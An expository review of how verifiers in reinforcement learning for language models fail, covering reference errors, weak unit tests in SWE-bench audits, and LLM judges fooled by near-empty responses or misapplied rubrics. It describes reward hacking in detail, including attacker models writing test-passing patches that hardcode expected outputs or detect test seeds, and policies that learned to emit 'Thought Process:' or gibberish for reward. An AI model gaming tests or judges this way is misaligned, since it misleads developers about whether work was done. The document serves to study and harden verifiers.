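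Xu and colleagues propose TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks an answer only when Prime Verifier rejects it. This adds about 6 percent to the computation needed for training. The gain can be largest on hard prompts. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for about 50 percent of the prompts, while the larger models that Xu and colleagues used as judges found none for 35 percent. With GRPO, the 15 percent of prompts for which only the judges found a correct rollout would have provided no learning signal under Prime Verifier alone.

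With TinyV, a Qwen model's score rose from 58.6 to 68.7 percent on Xu and colleagues' benchmark of hard-to-verify answers. Its score rose by only one point on the standard MATH test and fell by about one on AMC problems. TinyV can reverse a rejection but not an acceptance, so it leaves every existing false positive in place and may add new ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers tend to fail through brittle parsing, while model judges are more open to reward hacking.

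### Wrong and incomplete references

Testing a verifier on rewrites of the reference can't reveal that the reference is wrong. If the reference is a mistyped number, every rewrite of it counts as correct, and a verifier that accepts them all gets a perfect score. To find such errors, someone has to check the reference against the problem.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, read 20 answers from a dataset that was supposed to contain only wrong ones and found that 8 were right. Earlier researchers had built the dataset to study training on bad labels, by collecting answers from a small Qwen model that disagreed with the references. In some cases the checker had missed that the answer and the reference were equal. In others the problem had several valid answers and the reference listed only one, so even a perfect comparison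 would have rejected the rest.

Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong answer with the list, and GPT-5 reviewed the pairs that Math-Verify had not matched. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of GPT-5's judgments by hand, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated the process. They found no errors in the last sample of 100, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. In total, they removed 16.4 percent of the dataset because the supposedly wrong answers were correct. GPT-5 Pro had found incomplete references for 9.0 percent of the dataset.

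The 16.4 percent is hard to reconcile with 8 out of 20. If it were the true share, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct answers only about once in a hundred tries. Zhu and Kang call their figure a minimum, and the procedure may well have missed some correct answers. But it could also have removed some wrong ones, because the judge's instructions were lenient. The judge had to accept a bare "Yes" when the question was whether a certain fraction exists and the reference gave the fraction. It also had to accept 11 when the reference was 11 in base 6, which is 7 in base 10. This leniency suited Zhu and Kang's purpose, since removing too much would only make the dataset smaller. A developer deciding which answers to reward would need stricter instructions.

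Reference errors were much more common in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases. Each question comes with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The verifier runs both the policy's query and the reference query, then compares the results. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 training examples. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled any disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62 percent.

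A faulty query doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, because it may still return the right rows from the database in use. When it returns the wrong rows, it has the same effect on the verifier as a mistyped number. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. To measure this fairly, Zhu and Kang also needed a corrected test set, because the data company Arcwise had already found errors in 161 of the 498 examples in the test set they used.

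## Unit tests as evidence that code is correct

Passing a suite of unit tests shows only that a program behaved as expected on the inputs tried. BIRD's verifier has the same weakness, because a wrong database query can pass if it happens to return the right rows from the one database in use.

Suppose a task asks for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The suite has three tests: 2000 and 2024 should return True, and 2023 should return False. This program passes all three:

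```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

A fourth test on 2028 would catch it. Replacing the second line with `return year % 4 == 0` makes the error harder to catch, because the program is then wrong only for years divisible by 100 but not by 400, such as 1900 and 2100. It would pass tests on all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 but fail a single test on 2100. Checking that the tests run every line wouldn't help, because any test runs the only line in the function body.

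Researchers in automated program repair call a patch (a set of edits to existing code) plausible if it passes a given test suite, and correct only if it meets the requirement. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem of plausible but wrong patches back to systems that predate language models. It describes an older study in which Long and Rinard found that such patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the search consider more kinds of edit led to fewer correct repairs when the search stopped at an early plausible patch.

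SWE-bench builds each task from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code change that resolved it. Its verifier runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the developers' fix, called the reference patch, is applied. The second set passes both before and after the fix, to show that nothing else broke. The tests are known to distinguish the original code from the reference patch, but they may not have been tried on any other version. This is narrower evidence than people assume when they take a pass to mean that the issue is solved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, for example, says that if the first set passes, "the edit solves the issue".

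### Patches that pass but behave differently

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (last revised in November 2026), Rajan (2026) audited the tests for the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that software engineers had screened for fairness. Rajan dropped one task because its reference patch did not pass. For each of the other 49, a language model acting as the attacker wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests that the fix had to turn from fail to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labeled as the fix to avoid.

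A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests and also behaved differently from the reference patch. Rajan first compared the text of the two patches, ignoring spacing and comments. If they differed, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both versions. Rajan ran it twice on the reference version to discard inputs whose results varied between runs. A task was hackable if it accepted at least one exploit.

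With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 patches passed across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the reference fix. On the other 11, or 22.4 percent of the 49 tasks, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. Without comparing patches to the reference fix, Rajan would have reported 28.6 percent, as the first version of the audit did.

Some of the exploits resemble the first leap-year program. One patch to Django, a web framework, was supposed to convert a block of binary data but always returned the bytes the test expected. A second test with different data would have caught it. Other exploits are less clear. According to the issue in another Django task, the code should return an empty result when the caller passes an empty list. The exploit handled only lists, while the reference patch handled any empty collection.

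Rajan read all the passing patches from this attacker and called that one borderline. If we count only patches that Rajan labeled as real hacks, 8 tasks (16.3 percent) are hackable. If we count only differences on inputs stated in the issue, 4 tasks (8.2 percent) are. These are all results of the same attack, so a reader needs to know which definition an audit used before comparing its rate with another audit's.

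The rate depends just as much on the attacker. Rajan repeated the attack using the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference patch and three times without it.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks, of 49 | Tasks with a difference on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
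| Sonnet 5.5, no excerpt | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

The tests were the same throughout, so an auditor who reported 22.4 percent without naming Sonnet 4 would make them look much safer than they are against a stronger model. Even the 57.8 percent is a minimum, because 35 of the 49 tasks were hackable in at least one of the three runs with the excerpt. Those runs gave similar results, but they all used the same 49 tasks, from 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the similarity is little evidence about the other 451 tasks. The rates also don't predict how often a policy would be rewarded for such patches during training, because a policy normally sees neither the tests nor the reference patch, and nobody has told it to cheat.

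In the three runs without the excerpt, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31 percent) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 with the excerpt. An attacker that hasn't been shown the fix can't reliably avoid it, and when a fix is only a line or two long, the shortest patch that passes is often the fix. The attacker named one of its patches "minimal true fix". An audit that counted every passing patch from an attacker as an exploit would have wrongly included these correct fixes.

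Rajan also used the public results of 134 systems to test whether ordinary models do better on hackable tasks. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run, these systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap exists because some tasks are easier to pass, honestly or not, so it doesn't prove that weak tests inflate scores. All 28 were among the 32 tasks on which the attacker could get any patch to pass, and the gap for those 32 was nearly as large, at 27.1 points. Hackable tasks stood out from other passable ones only after the three runs were pooled (p = 0.014). A correlation with leaderboard scores therefore can't replace checking the exploits.

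### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows what can pass the tests. Rajan examined what had already passed them in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers released the 5,016 rollouts they had trained it to imitate, having kept each one because its patch passed the tests. They therefore used the tests to select training data, although the training was not reinforcement learning.

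Rajan extracted 3,973 patches, set aside the 280 that matched the reference, and ran one differing patch per task in 12 projects. Of the 873 patches that gave a usable result, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4 percent of the 873) did so on a case that the issue describes.

The 19.4 percent is an upper bound on the share of wrong fixes that these comparisons exposed, because two correct programs can order or format their output differently. No person labeled the 169 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9 percent of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model, which had not seen those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 patches wrong. The rate is 6.4 percent if both models have to agree and 10.5 percent if either one is enough.

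One of the wrong fixes detected the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed security checks from a login service, and a third loaded only 400 of the 589 required components. The last two could easily be honest mistakes, but the tests rewarded all three in the same way, and a model trained on the data would learn from all of them.

In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. A language model had written these issues, and they did not always match the reference fix. If Rajan had treated every difference from the reference as an error, these patches would have been marked wrong for following the issue.

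Rajan found similar rates in a second training set, from R2E-Gym, where 16.7 percent of 485 patches differed on a case from the issue and the first reviewer judged 5.4 percent wrong. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, nine of 384 rewarded rollouts (2.3 percent) were wrong fixes. That audit used a stricter review, so the lower rate doesn't show that the data is cleaner. For two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated work that the original developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn full reward. Rajan makes no claim about how much such rewards harm a model, and cites a controlled training comparison by Chuyifei Zhang that found a difference of only 0.20 points.

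### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. Developers usually write them to check their own change, so the tests may depend on details that another correct solution wouldn't share. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

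They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests enforced a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when drawing diagrams. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem under any other function name therefore fails before any test runs. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the issue had not asked for. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

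OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so unfair tests should be unusually common here. The 59.4 percent corresponds to 82 tasks, or at least 16 percent of the full benchmark, which is still a lot for a benchmark built to exclude unfair tests. In 2024, three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select the 500. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that this screening checked only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch. It did not check whether they accept a wrong one, which is the error Rajan later measured.

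A model may also pass a strict test because it remembers the original project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced it in version 4.1. Training on such a task would reward remembering the original project over fixing the bug. Memory may also account for some of the correct fixes that Rajan's attacker returned unprompted. Rajan's sample includes all three tasks that OpenAI uses as examples of models reciting the original fix.

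OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of that benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated those tasks and marked 200 as broken. Engineers also reviewed the same 286, with five engineers per task, and marked 249 as broken.

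The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. Both figures may be low, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it could miss tests that accept wrong patches, which are recorded as successes.

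### How audits confirm a flaw

Three other audits looked for undeserved passes in coding and agent benchmarks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (*TestJack*, 2026) examined runs that had already passed and wrote new tests tailored to each one. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, 2026) told three leading models to cheat on command-line tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026) built BenchJack, a system that inspects a benchmark's code and writes an exploit for it.

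| Audit | Evidence | Who or what decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, attacks | Patch and reference give different results | Execution | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49 tasks, by attacker |
| Rajan, training data | The same, on a case the issue describes | Language models | 6.9% of 873 patches wrong |
| Yao and colleagues | A new test passes on the reference and fails on the patch | A language model, from the task description | 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs refuted |
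| Zhong and colleagues | A model told to cheat passes the verifier | A language model, with people checking 49 environments | 323 of 1,968 tasks hackable |
| Wang and colleagues | An exploit that attempts no task gets a high score | Execution | Near-perfect scores on 9 of 10 benchmarks |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Engineers read the issue and tests | People | 59.4% of 138 hard tasks flawed |

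Running the exploits is most convincing as evidence in BenchJack's case. They do none of the work, so any score they earn is undeserved and nobody has to judge the output. They mostly succeed because the agent can influence the test software, which is a different fault from missing test cases. BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, but Wang and colleagues report only ten working exploits, one for each benchmark, so the exploits' high scores don't confirm every flaw.

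A model told to cheat may solve the task anyway, as Rajan's attacker often did, so Zhong and colleagues used a model to judge whether each of 4,848 passing runs was a hack or a legitimate solution. It classed 75 percent as hacks. People checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes. If those 49 were typical, the judge would be wrong about fewer than about 6 percent of the 323 such environments. The check doesn't cover hacks that the judge mistook for legitimate solutions.

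Yao and colleagues combined test execution with model judgment. A model lists the requirements in the task description, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each. The test must pass on the reference and fail on the patch. A second model, working from the description alone, then rejects tests for unrequested behavior. If the description only implies a requirement and most of the evaluated models miss it, Yao and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the description and don't count it against the patch.

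The share of passing runs that were refuted varies widely between benchmarks, from 7.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified to 29.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5 percent on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's 113 tasks and their tests were written from scratch to avoid weak inherited tests. DeepSWE supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted runs, so the overall rate of 34.4 percent mostly reflects that benchmark.

Requiring tests to be justified from the description affects how many patches are overturned. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used a looser rule, counting any new test that the reference passed and the patch failed. It overturned 26.8 percent of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, more than three times the rate that Yao and colleagues found there. The two sets of patches came from different agents, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

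Rajan's results for DeepSWE show how much the count of wrong patches depends on judgment. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, 542 (40 percent) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. Two models screened the differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9 percent of all passing patches) and called 20 harmless and 15 uncertain.

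Yao and colleagues found that 43.5 percent of passes on DeepSWE were undeserved, while Rajan found 0.9 percent and presents that figure as a minimum. The two audits covered different models and versions of the benchmark, but Rajan's executed comparison alone flagged 40 percent of passes, close to the figure from Yao and colleagues. Model reviews then cleared nearly all of the passes Rajan had flagged. Both audits ran the code, so they disagree mainly about which differences from the reference make a patch wrong. Having engineers read a random sample of the disputed patches would help to settle this.

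### Repairing the tests

A developer can repair a hackable task by adding a test that passes on the reference patch and fails on the exploit. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write 111 such tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. In a separate run, one faulty test asserted that a Django function decodes HTML symbols, when it is meant to encode them, and another imported code from the wrong place. If a developer added a faulty test like these to a training task, even the reference patch would earn no reward.

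A bad repair test can also pass on both the reference solution and the exploit, and so block nothing. Rajan had a model judge whether each test would block its exploit, then ran the tests to check. Running them could settle 61 of the judge's 92 positive verdicts, and 31 of those 61 were correct. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference solution and 16 accepted the exploit. In the one run that had not first tested the repairs on the reference solution, the judge reported 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only 1.

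Running the tests also exposed two faults in Rajan's own software. Another experiment had overwritten the file of exploits, so some repair runs targeted the wrong patches. A script for applying patches dropped any part that didn't fit and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message. After Rajan required both checks for every repair, a later version of the system produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that had been confirmed by then in SWE-agent-LM's training data.

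A verifier that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions. Zhong and colleagues encountered this problem when they automated the repair of KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks. In their loop, a hacker model looks for an exploit, a fixer model changes the verifier to block it, and a solver confirms that an honest solution still passes. To save effort on KernelBench, they used the reference solution in place of the solver's. The reference never used a standard function for loading custom GPU code, so the fixer blocked that function without failing the check, even though the task's instructions demonstrate its use.

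The final verifier stopped every attack by two stronger models, but it rejected all of their honest solutions too. Zhong and colleagues then gave the fixer some of the rejected solutions and had it relax the rules. The attacks still failed, and 98 percent of one model's honest attempts and 92 percent of the other's now passed.

A model attempted each of 77 Terminal-Bench tasks from scratch after every repair. A stronger attacker's success rate fell from 39 to 17 percent, but the pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. Some of those lost passes may have been incomplete solutions that the old tests accepted. Others were correct, such as solutions to a statistics task that added a common refinement the new tests did not allow for. A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), adds a judge that prevents honest solutions from being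 sent to the fixer as exploits.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both errors together by running each model-written suite on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same issue. According to Rajan, only 9.21 percent of the suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

People have also repaired tests on a large scale. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark's maintainers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In total, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Many repairs added a missing requirement to the instructions. For example, one task's tests expected an application's name without its ".app" ending, so the instructions now say to remove that ending. For each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the maintainers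 kept the repair only if that solution passed.

This is a good check for tests that reject correct work, but the maintainers did much less about tests that accept wrong work. They found 34 tasks whose main problem was insufficient testing, added one check to one of them, and discarded the other 33. When Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks with Sonnet 5.5, the tests for 23 of them accepted an exploit that failed an extra test, which the reference passed. In one task, the code was supposed to rewrite database queries, and the exploit was a table with the 16 queries in the tests. An engineer working honestly from the instructions would never write that table, so the second engineer's solution could not have exposed the gap.

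## Language models as verifiers

Anyone who read that patch would see that it handled only 16 queries, but running the tests didn't show this. A model judge reads each response and can recognize that 180 minutes is the same as 3 hours without anyone writing a rule for it. But its standards aren't written in code that an auditor can inspect, so the auditor has to find out by experiment what the judge accepts.

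### How a judge's text becomes a reward

In mathematics, the judge's prompt usually contains the question, the policy's response, the reference answer and instructions for comparing the response with the reference. For open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, developers replace the reference with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. If they also include the policy's private reasoning, the judge can use it as evidence.

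What a judge sees still depends on how the answer is extracted. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), each judge received only the contents of the last filled box in a response, or the last 1,000 characters if there was no box. A policy could therefore put almost any text in front of the judge by leaving out the box.

The judge replies in words, and a program converts them into a number. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) told general-purpose judges to reply only YES or NO, which became rewards of 1 and 0. Other judges reason at length before giving a verdict, so the program has to find the verdict at the end of the reply. One judge used by Lyu and colleagues was instructed to box its verdict but wrote it between answer tags, so their program looked for both forms.

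A language model picks each word by giving every possible next word a score. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, express a one-word verdict as the difference between two of these scores:

F = score of "No" − score of "Yes"

The judge accepts the response if F is negative. Both scores depend on the whole prompt, and no separate step compares the answer with the reference. A correct answer should lower F, but a confident opening or a layout that often accompanies correct answers might also lower it.

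Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a policy responds to such a preference. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of eight settings. One policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Wang and colleagues introduced these preferences deliberately, so the results don't show how common such preferences are in ordinary judges.

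Some judges are classifiers, which return a label or a score instead of writing out their reasoning. To turn a score into a pass or fail, a developer has to choose a cutoff, and a stricter cutoff reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. They find that judges more often err toward accepting responses.

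### Judges that accept almost nothing as an answer

Zhao and colleagues first noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90 percent of all its responses.

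Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses, using more than 18,000 questions from five datasets. These included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. They also measured the judges' ordinary accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of human-labeled responses.

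| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
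| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of the near-empty responses and Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. A benchmark of ordinary attempts presumably contains few such responses, so accuracy on it doesn't reflect this difference. An auditor who tests only one near-empty response can also miss the weakness. On AIME problems, General-Verifier accepted "Solution" 0.1 percent of the time but "Thought process:" 87 percent of the time.

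Larger judges were not reliably safer. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer near-empty responses than those with 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge may solve the problem itself and compare its own answer with the reference, instead of checking the response. When they tested this by removing the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on school word problems and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH.

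On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. The judge could hardly have solved questions it hadn't seen, so something else must explain the remaining acceptances. Leaving out the question also makes some correct answers impossible to assess. In the TinyV example where the reference was "Any odd number of participants", a judge needs the question to know whether "odd" is enough.

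Prompting the judge to reason before its verdict, then taking a majority vote over five attempts, reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

The fix that worked was training the judge on examples of the failure. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 labeled responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer, which typically only restates what the problem asks for, and labeled it NO. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM-7B.

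None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the judge hadn't memorized them. It also agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did. But most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary labeled data. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model, had already reduced the average false-positive rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. The truncated answers removed most of the remaining false positives, including an 11 percent rate for "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning.

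### Later judges

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 models, among others. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge accepted at least one string from a large pool on more than 90 percent of the questions. This is a worst case, because a pool could contain hundreds of strings and each string replaced the whole response. The median acceptance rate for a single string was 30.3 percent. When Li and colleagues instead appended the strings to a wrong solution, the average acceptance rate was 27.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23 percent for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for Master-RM.

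They also trained policies against Qwen3-30B as the judge, with ten runs on MATH and ten on school word problems. Training collapsed into false positives in five of the MATH runs and three of the word-problem runs. After they retrained the judge to reject such strings, none of the 20 repeat runs collapsed.

Lyu and colleagues tested two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one near-empty string on 84.7 percent of 471 problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5 percent. An auditor therefore can't infer a judge's robustness from its release date or a related model. Both groups tested only open-weight judges, so the rates for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet may not hold for the models that replaced them.

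### A more accurate judge can be worse to train against

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with judges, first on fixed responses and then in training. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label whether each one matched the reference. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples.

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate is therefore one minus recall. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, the rule-based checkers' precision was between 98 and 100 percent everywhere, but their recall varied:

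| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

A fifth dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, covers subjects such as physics and finance, where answers take more varied forms. The rules also had lower recall for stronger policies, which solved harder problems whose answers they more often failed to match.

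Huang and colleagues then gave judges only the responses that Math-Verify had rejected. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted 49 percent of the correct ones on average, and 68 percent of the responses it accepted were correct. They fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. The new judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, scored 62 and 73 percent on the same two measures.

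The fine-tuned DeepSeek judge was better than the original on both measures, but it gave worse results as a source of reward. Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on DeepScaleR with different verifiers and compared the best average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The policy reached 55.0 with Math-Verify alone, 57.3 with Math-Verify and the original judge, and 55.6 with Math-Verify and the fine-tuned judge.

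GPT-4o served as an oracle, rescoring responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close until about step 450, when the training reward jumped. The oracle reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The two rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. After training on WebInstruct-Verified with this judge, the policy scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, down from 36.4 percent before training. Training with Math-Verify alone raised the score to 41.4 percent.

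A developer who had stopped any of these runs early would have seen nothing wrong. GPT-4o, the oracle, has a milder form of the same weakness. It accepted 14.6 percent of the near-empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests. If it also accepted such responses in these runs, the true gap was wider than the measured one.

Huang and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned and original judges doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the prompts also differed. The fine-tuned judges' prompt included the question, while the original models' prompt included only the answer and the reference. Zhao and colleagues found that showing the question can greatly increase false positives. When Huang and colleagues attacked the judges directly, fine-tuning appeared to worsen some weaknesses and reduce others. Acceptance of unsupported claims to be correct rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent, while acceptance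 of gibberish fell from 20.8 to 10.6 percent. Gibberish was still one of the two exploits that the policy found, partly because what a policy learns also depends on how often it writes such responses.

The classifiers did much better. Across the six main kinds of attack, the two versions of xVerify accepted at most 1.1 percent of the responses, even though their input also included the question. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with the larger version as the judge. The training and oracle rewards never differed by more than 0.004, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME was highest at the end of the run, at 21.7 percent. This was a single run, and a stronger policy might find errors that this one didn't.

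Huang and colleagues suggest that classifiers are harder to fool because they write no reasoning that a misleading response could steer, and because their training concentrates on separating right answers from wrong ones. The training seems more important. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B also replied with a single word, yet it accepted most near-empty responses. Multi-sub RM, which was trained on labeled verdicts, rejected nearly all of them.

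### Rubrics and the limits of a better judge

A rubric splits a judgment into smaller ones. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that it earns:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also allows negative weights, although every weight in its training data was positive.

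Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 6 points for listing the warning signs that need urgent care and 4 for recommending rest and fluids. A response that only lists the warning signs should earn 0.6. If the judge also gives it credit for recommending rest, it has misapplied a criterion, which a better judge would not do. But if a response meets both criteria and also invents a dangerous drug dose, even a perfect judge would give it 1.0, because the rubric doesn't mention doses. A better judge makes the reward match the rubric more closely, which helps only to the extent that the rubric has the right criteria.

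Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two failures separately. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, scored the same responses with the same rubrics. Any gap between the judge's reward and the panel's therefore came from how the judge and the panel applied the criteria.

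Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Some of these rejected credits would occur without hacking, because a judge's random errors also show up as new credits. The clearer sign of hacking is that GPT-4o-mini's reward kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving.

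The errors fell into three groups of similar size. A judge credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The most common single error was to accept a response that met only half of a two-part requirement, even though the instructions required the judge to return true only if every part was met. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models made each type of error in nearly the same proportions.

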